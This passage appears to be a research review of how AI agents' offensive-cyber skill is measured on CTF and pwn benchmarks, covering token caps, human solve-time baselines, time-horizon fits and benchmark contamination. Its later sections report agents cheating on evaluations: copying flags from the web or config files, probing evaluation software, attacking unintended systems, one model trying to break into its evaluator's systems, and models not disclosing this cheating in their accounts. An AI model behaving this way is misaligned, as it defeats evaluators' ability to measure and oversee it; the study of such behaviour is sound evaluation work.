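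Comparing token use between models is much less informative than changing one model's budget, because a weak model may use more tokens simply by taking longer to fail. In CyberBinGym, Kimi K3 exploited none of the 100 tasks, at an average cost of $38.34 and 5.8 hours per task. Codex exploited 20, at $28.11 and 2.1 hours per task. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) likewise found no reliable link between token use and success among ten models, whose averages ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run.

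### What a failure under a cap means

A failure under a token cap shows only that the agent didn't solve the challenge in that attempt, with that harness and budget. If the agent was still making progress when it reached the limit, a larger budget might have been enough. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A failure at 10 million tokens would therefore not have shown whether the model could finish with more.

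The share of runs that reach a limit indicates how much that limit may be lowering scores. With a two-hour limit in ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. In CyberBinGym, the nominal limit was 1,000 model calls and Codex used an average of 286, so at most about 28 of its 100 runs can have reached the limit. Codex failed on 80 tasks, so at least about 50 of the failed runs ended for another reason.

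Some agents stop before using their full token budget because they conclude that the task is impossible, so a larger budget doesn't help them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this in ExploitGym. They may sometimes have been right, since Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that every bug in the benchmark is exploitable.

Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench after refusing all 117 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing 106. These scores measure the models' safeguards and are almost no evidence of their skill.

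Other agents keep running without making progress. *CTFusion* (2026) describes pwn attempts in which the agent's script waited indefinitely for output that the program never sent. A time limit on each command would fix this, but a longer attempt would only extend the wait. In one CyberBinGym task, Kimi K3 pursued a flaw in font-processing code that ordinary input to the program never reaches. A new attempt might have chosen a better target, but more time on the same plan would not have helped.

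Extra compute also helps less when the agent can't check its work. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. A pwn solver normally gets much better feedback, but it can misread that feedback, for example by mistaking a meaningless number for a leaked address. In very long attempts, the harness may also lose an exact address or distance when it condenses the history. In late 2025, Irregular listed losing such details and failing to abandon dead ends among the main weaknesses of models in long operations.

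The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on whether the agent can fail safely. Heelan points out that an agent can search for an exploit offline and use it after finding one that works, but an intruder inside a real network may lose access after one wrong action. A large token budget therefore helps more in a pwn contest than in such an intrusion.

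## Human solve time as a measure of difficulty

The first tasks a token cap cuts off are those that take people longest. Researchers base the human time for a challenge on the first correct submission in a competition, the time an expert took to solve it, or an expert's estimate. Some studies mix all three in one dataset, although the figures can differ severalfold for the same challenge.

### What each figure measures

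First-solve time is the time from a challenge's release to the first correct submission by any human team. It records only the fastest team's result, and many teams never solve the challenge. It is easy to collect and reflects what players did, whereas organisers usually set a challenge's points before anyone has played it.

Researchers set a timed baseline by asking a skilled person to do the task and recording how long it takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, for METR's software tasks. They averaged only the successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks, so the averages probably understate how long a typical professional would need.

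Solve time also depends on who attempts the task. On a set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) lists solve times for CorpoFeed, which was probably a pwn challenge, since it involved calculating an offset with a debugger. Experts averaged 37 minutes and beginners three hours. Some people never finish, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes harder CTF challenges that novices and technical users found very difficult even with eight hours and a chatbot.

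Experts can estimate how long a task would take. Estimating takes little effort and can be done for tasks too long to time repeatedly, but nobody knows how wrong an estimate is without a timed attempt. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and used estimates for the rest.

### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

The best-known use of first-solve time is in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for several earlier results. Its 40 CTF tasks come from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and their first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Sixteen of the tasks are cryptography and only two are pwn.

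The researchers tested eight models, giving each one attempt of up to 15 steps per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the tasks. Models solved about three-quarters of the tasks with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes and none of the longer ones. The next task took the first human team 20 minutes, so the models' limit could have been anywhere between 11 and 20 minutes.

A few months later the sharp cutoff was gone. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for AI safety, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American institute ran o1 and four older models on Cybench, with ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt. Grouping its results by first-solve time gives this pattern:

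| First-solve time | Tasks | Solved at least once by any of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 minutes | 11 | 11 |
| 20 to 75 minutes | 13 | 7 |
| 78 minutes or more | 16 | 0 |

First-solve time perfectly separated the easiest tasks from the hardest, but it was much less useful in the middle group. One model solved a 42-minute cryptography task in all ten attempts, while no model solved a 29-minute one.

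Meta later found the same kind of exception when it compared four open-weight models. Some of them did better on Cybench's "hard" tasks than on its "medium" ones, and those labels are also based on how quickly humans solved each task.

By 2026 Cybench could barely distinguish between the best models. *CT0* (2026) reports that, with three attempts at each of 33 Cybench challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 27 and alias3, a specialised security model, solved 28. The best systems had gone from under 20% to over 80% in two years. In November, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 40 tasks with the strongest harness, including at least 21 of the 22 that no model had solved in the 2024 test. Published solutions to these old tasks, and agents that look them up, may have inflated some scores. *CT0* switched to Cybench's guided subtasks, where the strongest reference model scored 56.1% with one attempt and a small budget.

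### How a race changes the clock

Suppose a challenge takes a team ten hours on average, and 50 equally good teams start at the same moment. If their solve times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one team is still working after t hours is e^(−t/10). The chance that all 50 are still working is

(e^(−t/10))^50 = e^(−5t)

The first team's solve time also follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 12 minutes. A typical team takes 50 times as long, or 10 hours.

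The exponential distribution exaggerates the effect because it allows a team to finish almost instantly. In a real pwn challenge, even a lucky team has to read the program and write the exploit. The right-hand column below assumes that every team needs at least two hours, plus a random amount of time that averages eight hours, so the average for a single team is still ten hours.

| Teams in the race | Average first solve, no minimum | Average first solve, two-hour minimum |
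|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 8 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| 50 | 12 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 500 | 1 minute | 2 hours 1 minute |

With the minimum, the first-solve time for 50 teams is too short by a factor of about five instead of 50. The bias therefore depends on how much work no team can skip, which varies by challenge. A challenge that depends on a sudden insight is closer to the middle column, and one that requires hours of reverse engineering is closer to the right-hand column.

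The number of competitors matters too. Cybench's four contests ranged from about 500 teams to 4,493. The largest, run by the training company HackTheBox, didn't publish first-solve times, so Zhang and colleagues used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, which would miss a faster solve by any other team.

Playing order, however, inflates the recorded time. A team that spends three hours on other challenges and then solves a pwn challenge in 30 minutes has a recorded time of three and a half hours. The HackTheBox times are especially prone to this because they all run from the start of the contest, and the eight teams had the whole set of challenges to work through. That contest supplied 17 of Cybench's tasks, more than any other.

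Team size also complicates solve times. If four people work on one challenge for an hour, the recorded time is one hour, but the solve may have taken up to four hours of labour. If they each take a different challenge, the recorded time reflects one person's work. First-solve records don't show which way a team worked.

Release times are also easy to get wrong. Some organisers publish challenges in waves, so timing from the start of the contest overstates solve times for later waves. One Cybench task, MOTP, had four solvers by 4 hours and 52 minutes into its contest. The organisers had released a second wave at four hours but hadn't recorded which challenges were in it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that MOTP was in the second wave because it was labelled easy, and recorded a time of 52 minutes. If it was in the first wave, the time should be 292 minutes.

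A more basic problem since 2025 is that the fastest team may be using an AI agent. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent, built from publicly available components, that placed first in a contest against student teams. A first-solve time from such a contest may reflect the work of an agent, or of a person correcting one, so records from 2022 to 2024 are more useful than newer ones for comparing models with humans.

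### How researchers fit a time horizon

A list of tasks with human times lets researchers describe a model's ability as a length of time. METR's method, which Kwa and colleagues introduced, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model solves a task, t is the task's human time, and h and β are estimated by the fit. The 50% time horizon, h, is the human time at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 10 to 20 hours.

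If a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, then for a 15-minute task log₂(60/15) is 2, so p = σ(1.2), or 77%. For a four-hour task, the logarithm is −2 and p is 23%. The model reaches 80% when β × log₂(h/t) equals 1.39, at a task length of about 12 minutes. Its 80% horizon is therefore about one-fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with METR's data, where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Readers need to know which success rate each horizon uses before comparing two of them.

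A model with a horizon of 12 minutes at 80% may always solve some 12-minute tasks and never solve others, rather than solving each one in four attempts out of five. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the curve gave the true chance of success for each task and attempts were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Much of what looks like chance on the curve therefore comes from consistent differences between tasks that take people equally long.

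Nguyen and Fithian also estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks were software engineering, so the flat stretch may not exist for pwn, but the same check would be worth running on any cyber suite before treating each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty.

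### How fast cyber horizons have grown

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the 50% horizon on its cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The human times came from experts' estimates.

In February 2026, AISI calculated a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with just under threefold at the earlier rate. Leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

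When AISI published the estimate in May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well above the trend, but the suite could not show how far above. Estimating that requires tasks that a model often fails, and both models solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Even if a model could not solve one in five tasks of this length, there would be a 26% chance that none of those were among the six (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). AISI also had few human timings for these six tasks, so both the models' success rates and the task lengths are least certain in the range needed to measure the newest models.

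The token cap keeps the models comparable. Without it, success rates were also so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. A larger token budget lengthens the horizon, so each horizon applies only to the budget used to measure it.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gives an independent estimate from public benchmarks, based on 552 tasks from five datasets that range from single terminal commands to Cybench challenges. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes on these tasks, compared with AISI's figure of over an hour for the same period. In Peters's data, the horizon doubled roughly every five months.

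First-solve times could account for much of this gap. Of the five datasets, only Cybench had human times from real competitors. Peters, a software engineer, used those times as reference points when estimating times for the other CTF tasks with help from a language model. If the fastest teams in the world needed a tenth of an ordinary expert's time, a one-hour horizon would be measured as six minutes. Peters accepts that this may explain a large part of the difference from METR's software results too. But each model also had only one attempt of at most 25 tool calls on each CTF task, which would lower the horizon by itself.

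An error of this kind doesn't necessarily affect the doubling time. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time does change if the error grows with difficulty. For example, if the true time is proportional to the first-solve time raised to the power 1.25, each doubling in first-solve time is 1.25 doublings in true time, and a five-month doubling time becomes four months. Nobody has timed enough experts on old contest challenges to know whether the error grows like this.

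Peters later helped form the group Lyptus Research, which repeated the exercise with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the models' 50% horizon on the new study's 291 tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours.

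| Estimate | Source of the human times | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | First solves and AI-assisted estimates | 50% | 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Expert estimates | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Study with ten professionals | 50% | 5.7 months |

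Doubling times of roughly five to eight months, found with such different measures of human solve time, are good evidence that models' general cyber ability was growing quickly. The time horizons are much less certain, because they may change tenfold depending on how human time is measured. All of these suites also mix pwn with other skills.

### Whether human time orders pwn challenges

Cybench has two pwn tasks, and the models in the 2024 government test did better on the one that took human teams longer to solve. Human teams first solved "network-tools" after 43 minutes, but none of the five models solved it in a combined 50 attempts. "Delulu" had a first-solve time of 75 minutes, and three of the models solved it, in 100%, 90% and 10% of their attempts.

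Two tasks are too few to show that human solve time is a poor measure of difficulty for pwn challenges. A ranking unrelated to difficulty would put a pair in the wrong order half the time, and a good ranking would sometimes do so too. Human solve times may also have put these two tasks in the wrong order. If the leading teams left Delulu until they had finished other challenges, its 75 minutes include time spent on those challenges.

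Human solve time matches model success more closely on Cybench's six reverse engineering tasks. All five models solved the three that took human teams 2, 6 and 20 minutes, and none solved the three that took 45 minutes or more. The pattern does not hold across categories. The models solved the 20-minute reverse engineering task, "Crushing", in 42 of 50 attempts, but a 9-minute web task in only five. One plausible reason is that people spend much of their time in reverse engineering reading, which a model does in seconds. A web task can be quick for a person who spots the trick but still require a series of exact interactions with a server, which early agents often got wrong.

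Heap and kernel challenges may differ in the same way. In the Ricerca study, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved three of six kernel challenges and none of seven heap challenges. The earlier calculation put its heap solve rate at no more than about 35%. On a curve with β = 0.6, a drop in success rate from 50% to 35% corresponds to tasks that take people about twice as long. If human time determined the agent's success, the heap challenges would therefore take human players at least twice as long as the kernel ones. That is possible, but it fits poorly with Fujiwara and colleagues' surprise at how well the agents did on kernels. They didn't report human times, and with so few challenges the kernel rate could be much lower than 50%.

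Ranking these challenges by human solve time probably gives a different order from ranking them by difficulty for an agent. A person new to a kernel challenge spends time setting up a virtual machine, waiting for it to restart after each crash and reading unfamiliar system code. An agent can do much of this quickly, and the published techniques it needs may already be in its training data. In a heap challenge, an experienced player with a debugger can notice within minutes that a list of free blocks is corrupt, which Claude Code failed to do. A minute of setup adds as much to human solve time as a minute of diagnosis, although diagnosis was harder for the agent.

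A step that is short for an expert can stop an AI system, as happened on the CorpoFeed challenge. A novice working with an AI agent framework took seven hours on it, longer than any of the people in the comparison. The framework couldn't use the debugger correctly, so the novice calculated the offset by hand, according to *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* A better connection to the debugger might have removed most of the difficulty for the framework without changing the challenge or how long people take to solve it.

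Human and model difficulty match more closely for the hardest challenges. The kernel problem that models failed to solve at DiceCTF was also the hardest in the pwn category. Macaulay and colleagues find a similar match across categories, with race conditions, unusual program logic and new mathematical cryptography among the hardest material in benchmarks and still difficult for agents in live contests. In the Cybench table, too, human solve time was a good guide to which tasks were hardest, but a poor guide to the order of the middle ones.

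No published time horizon appears to cover pwn alone. The public datasets that Peters used include binary exploitation, but the results combine all categories, as AISI's do. Researchers could look up first-solve times for the 28 Ricerca challenges, which came from public contests, and check whether they predict the agents' results. But many teams were already using agents when those contests took place, so the times may not reflect human skill alone. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' results instead of timing people. Those predictions couldn't show whether human times and models' results are related, because they assume that they are. A proper test would require timing experts as they attempt a new set of stack, heap and kernel challenges without AI.

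## Solving a challenge or recalling its answer

Most public benchmarks reuse challenges from past contests, and many of the solutions have been online for years. A challenge's solution may have been in the model's training data, and an agent with internet access may find it during the test. The scoring script checks only the flag, so it gives a recalled or looked-up answer the same credit as one the model worked out.

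### Four ways to a correct flag

A model can recall an answer if its training data included the challenge's write-up or flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly failed to download the program it was meant to examine, then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. This run counts against a claim that the model can solve such challenges, because it couldn't get the flag for a new challenge this way.

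A model can also apply a technique it learned from write-ups of other challenges. This doesn't count against it, because human players learn the same way. In *CTFusion*, for example, an agent read general material on binary exploitation before solving "target_practice", an easy challenge in which the program jumps to whatever address the user enters. The agent still had to examine the program and work out which address to send. Another agent solved the challenge without searching the web.

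Looking up the answer during the test does count against a claim of ability. In one run that Milner and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from that. Real attackers also look up public exploits, so finding them is a useful skill, but it isn't the skill a pwn score is supposed to measure.

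Finally, an agent can obtain the flag without exploiting the program, usually because of a mistake in the test setup. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had taken a Cybench answer from a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. A flag obtained this way shows that the test was faulty and gives almost no evidence that the agent can exploit programs.

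In pwn, recalling a write-up is less of a shortcut than recalling a flag. The write-up gives the solver the bug and the plan, but they still have to leak an address from the current run, adjust the offsets and get the exploit to work on the server. A model that does this has shown it can carry out an exploit, but not that it could have found the bug or devised the plan.

Milner and colleagues estimated how common these cases are by tracing how six models obtained 1,056 correct flags on 240 public challenges. The agents had carried out an attack for 72.9% of the flags and had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, for example by solving a puzzle without running any code. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) had neither kind of support. For 151 of them, the flag was exposed in the environment. Only 17 involved recall or lookup, and human reviewers attributed nine of these to recall from training.

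These figures cover all categories, so the shares for pwn may differ. The method also can't detect when a model remembers a write-up and carries out the attack it describes, so such a run would count among the 72.9%. Nine recalled flags out of 1,056 is good evidence that models rarely recite flags, but it doesn't show how often they remember solutions.

### What each control leaves open

Researchers use several controls, and each one blocks only some of these routes:

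| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges newer than the training cutoff | Recall of the write-up or flag | Lookup, if write-ups are already online, and exposed flags |
| Private challenges | Recall and lookup, as long as the set stays private | Exposed flags, and errors that outsiders can't check for |
| Templates with randomized memory layouts | Reuse of memorized addresses and distances | Recall of the general plan |
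| Random flags | Recall or lookup of the flag itself | Recall or lookup of the method, and exposed flags |
| No internet access | Lookup | Recall and exposed flags |
| Reading the transcripts | Most visible lookups and exposed flags, if reviewers discard those runs | Recall of a method that the agent then carries out |

None of these controls prevents a model from using familiar techniques, and they shouldn't, because that is part of the ability being tested.

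Combining controls works better than relying on one. Fujiwara and colleagues, for example, used post-cutoff challenges, random flags and transcript review. ExploitBench's randomized checks make a memorized answer useless, but a model could still remember how someone exploited the same bug.

Blocking the internet also prevents agents from using it to install software and read documentation. As a compromise, CAISI's cyber tests now allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

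Milner and colleagues tried a quick method of transcript review that looked only at the command that first produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags won by an attack as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it didn't help distinguish the two. Reviewers have to read the whole sequence of commands, because the same command can be a normal step in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

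Some researchers try to detect memorization by changing a challenge's appearance while leaving the solution the same. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) generated 24 versions of each of 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode and ran 13 model configurations on them. Renaming the variables and functions made little difference. Scores stayed above 88% when the researchers inserted any one kind of useless code, but fell to 64% with four kinds at once and to 28% with a tool that scrambles the whole program.

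The renaming result is good evidence that the models weren't relying on familiar names. The larger drops are harder to interpret, because scrambled code is harder to read even for a solver who has never seen the original. Many of the challenges were also very simple.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested recall more directly by giving models only the description of each of 88 reverse engineering challenges and asking for its flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly. No model produced a complete flag from the NYU benchmark.

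They then renamed challenges that each model had already solved and ran the model again. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 percentage points and GPT-5 lost 30. No model lost more than five points on picoCTF. If memorization caused the drops, they should have been larger on picoCTF, where the models recalled more flags.

Chance may explain much of the drop on the NYU challenges. Suppose a model solves half of a set 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Among the challenges it solves in one run, its expected success rate in a second run is

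(0.9² + 0.5²) / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 76%

It would lose 24 points even if the challenges had not changed. Each model ran only once on each version, so the experiment can't separate this variation between runs from the effect of the new names. The NYU challenges are harder, so success on them probably varies more between runs, which would also explain their larger drop.

### Dreadnode's audit

The largest audit of cheating on CTF tasks is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode. The audit tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Thirteen of the tasks were cryptography, and none was a pwn challenge. The agents could search the web and open pages, and each run was limited to 30 minutes.

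Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. One set didn't mention cheating. Another told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the test system. The strictest set also listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

A language model reviewed every transcript, and a program then searched for signs the reviewer had missed, most of which were in long transcripts. The reviewer rechecked any disagreements, and a person settled any that remained. The researchers excluded one model's results under the standard rule because the model had ended most tasks without really attempting them.

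| Instructions | Correct flag | Correct flag without cheating | Share of correct flags with cheating | Runs with any attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard rule | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Strict rule with a warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

When the instructions did not mention cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Removing the runs with cheating lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 got ten correct flags, only two of them without cheating, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold.

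However, 26.1% underestimates the models' ability, because an agent that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the task without it. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks without cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight honest solves to 20, with no cheated passes. The overall rate of honest solves rose to 36.0%, which is probably a better estimate of ability. By that measure, cheating inflated the original pass rate by about five or six points, not 15.

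The definition of cheating also makes the original gap look larger. The researchers counted a search as cheating if it named the challenge or its contest, whether or not the agent found anything useful. Some of the passes labeled as cheating may therefore have been genuine solves.

Instructions greatly reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Under the strict rule, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Web cheating fell from 161 runs to 25, while attempts to find the answer in the test system rose from 15 to 20. Individual models' results are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. The researchers estimate that a model's score could change by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

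### Why earlier audits found less

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. This is often called the NIST audit because CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kouremetis and colleagues report that the Meerkat study of April 2026 found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

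These percentages have different denominators. The NIST figure is a share of all runs, and Dreadnode's rate on that basis is 15.4% (78 cheated passes out of 506 runs). The Meerkat figure is a share of successful runs, and Dreadnode's rate on that basis is 37.1%. Dreadnode's rates are therefore about 50 times NIST's and 11 times Meerkat's.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have included instructions that suppressed cheating. Such instructions can't explain the difference from the findings of NIST's CAISI, because the center says its Cybench prompts didn't forbid models from looking up flags or solutions.

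The models are a more likely reason. CAISI analysed old logs, mostly from models released before mid-2025, and found successful lookups only by OpenAI's o3 (one case) and GPT-5 (three cases). These were the newer and more capable of OpenAI's models in the set. Dreadnode tested models from 2026, which are better at finding things online.

Differences in tools and definitions probably matter too. Dreadnode's agents had a search tool, whereas CAISI's had to go online through general programming tools. CAISI counted only successes that resulted from cheating, and Meerkat counted only confirmed use of a solution or tampering with the tests, but Dreadnode counted every correct flag from a run with any sign of cheating.

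Results from Milner and colleagues suggest that these differences matter. They also used 2026 models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but their harness had no dedicated search tool by default, and they classified each flag by how the agent first obtained it. They found that only 1.6% of correct flags came from recall or lookup. Nobody has changed the models, tools and definitions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each affects the result.

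Even a low rate of cheating can matter under pass@k, because one cheated run earns credit for the challenge. If a model has a 5% chance of finding the answer online in each attempt, it has a 23% chance of finding it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵). At 0.3% per attempt, the chance is 1.5%.

CAISI found a higher rate of cheating on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known vulnerabilities. In at least 4.8% of the logs, an agent succeeded by producing the required effect on the server without using the vulnerability it was supposed to exploit. Keeping the challenge private or randomizing the flag would not prevent this, because the weakness is in the rule for deciding what counts as success.

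### The AI Security Institute's findings

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model the institute tested for cheating tried to cheat. AISI counts actions outside a task's scope as cheating, as well as those the rules explicitly forbid. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

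Britain's safety institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's audit, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks with no instructions about cheating, 30.4% with the standard rule and 8.7% with the strict one. The two results are compatible because AISI's tasks also had rules, although the tasks and tools differed.

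AISI used a language model to detect cheating and treats the resulting rates as minimums, because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal. Asking the models what they had done didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

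In one case, AISI had accidentally set up an unsolvable task. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

The main consequence for scores is the extra work of checking them for cheating. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published results and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. This makes its cyber scores more trustworthy than those from developers who report only whether the flag was correct. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed documents from four developers that report cyber evaluations and found no mention of checking those results for cheating.

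These checks take time, and AISI warns that they may become less effective as models find less obvious ways to cheat. AISI also doesn't want to remove internet access from every test, because a capable attacker would have it. On 28 July, a week after the cheating report came out, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system during an evaluation with internet access.

### Old challenges and fresh ones

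If models solved old challenges mainly from memory, they should do much worse on new ones. *CTFusion* makes this comparison most directly. It tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two harnesses, on 180 NYU challenges from 2017 to 2023 and on five live contests in 2025. Each pairing of model and harness had up to three attempts per challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

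The average success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the live ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 16.9% to 7.1%, and the other two models' rates also fell by more than half.

The live challenges may have been harder. The researchers compared the contests using the weights that the website CTFtime assigns to events, based on participation, results and votes. The average weight was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the old ones. Three of the live contests had weights of about 25, below the old average, while the other two had weights of 55 and 69. But these weights rate whole events, so they don't measure how difficult the individual challenges were.

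The time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how much harder the live challenges would have to be. With β = 0.6, as in the earlier example, a fall from 14.4% to 6.3% corresponds to tasks that take people

2^(0.92 / 0.6) ≈ 2.9

times as long, where 0.92 is the difference between the two success rates on the curve's logarithmic scale. If the live challenges took human players about three times as long, difficulty alone would explain the whole gap. That is a plausible difference between a student competition and a set of open international contests.

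The researchers also told two of the models not to use any knowledge of the old challenges from training. The success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Less recall may partly explain the drop, but the instruction was to avoid all "pre-trained knowledge", which could also discourage the models from using ordinary techniques. The difference is 14 solves out of 360, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the results were independent.

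Letting agents search the web had a much clearer effect. One harness averaged 12.6% on the old challenges without a search tool and 24.1% with one. The researchers found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly from an outside source. The instructions required every run to begin with a web search, so agents might have cheated less without that requirement.

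In two comparisons outside binary exploitation, models did not do consistently better on older or better-documented material. *AICrypto* (2025) has 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online and 65 without, and models did no better on those with solutions. In *PentestEval* (2025), models had no consistent advantage on vulnerabilities disclosed before their training cutoff. Differences in difficulty could hide an effect in both cases, for example if organisers are more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges.

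### Whether memory explains pwn scores

Having solutions in their training data seems to have helped older models little, if at all. The three models in *CTFusion* averaged 10.8% on the 34 old pwn challenges, although solutions to many of the challenges had been public for years. The best combination of model and harness solved six.

Newer models then did much better on challenges whose write-ups they couldn't have memorized. The two agents in the Ricerca study captured 39% and 57% of the flags, and contest teams used models to solve nearly all the new pwn challenges at the 2026 DiceCTF qualifiers. The newer agents had more time and better harnesses, so this isn't a controlled comparison of old and new challenges.

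Irregular found that success rates on the hard tasks in its private set rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Scores on the public Cybench tasks also rose sharply that year, reaching 82% in November. Memorizing public answers alone shouldn't have raised scores on Irregular's private tasks. However, its set mixes pwn with other skills, and the harnesses changed over time, so we can't tell from these results how much models improved at pwn alone.

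Meta's results seem to suggest the opposite. The four open-weight models it tested solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the public Cybench tasks, but only 8% to 17% of the private pwn challenges with randomized layouts. However, only two Cybench tasks are pwn, so the two sets differ in the skills they test as well as in whether they are public. There were also only 12 private challenges, so one more solve would raise a model's score by about eight points.

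Memorized answers probably explain little of the recent success on fresh pwn challenges. They may have inflated scores on old public sets, but probably by less than the factor of two in *CTFusion*, since some of that gap likely comes from differences in difficulty. In tests with open internet access, looking up answers is a more serious problem, and a pwn score from such a test shows little about a model's ability unless someone has read the transcripts.

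Learned technique probably explains much more of the scores than recalled answers do. Developers and researchers also train agents on write-ups, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that if the training and test challenges come from the same contests, higher scores may partly reflect familiarity with the format. An agent trained this way may be skilled and still do worse on an unfamiliar kind of target.

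This limits what fresh challenges can prove, because a new program can contain a familiar bug. Macaulay and colleagues observed that the web exploitation challenges models still couldn't solve had no published precedent, and that such challenges became easier for models once somebody wrote a solution. If pwn works the same way, models will do best on the types of bug that players have documented most thoroughly. They aren't confined to published methods, though, as Mythos Preview's new technique for an old V8 bug showed.

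## From puzzles to hardened software

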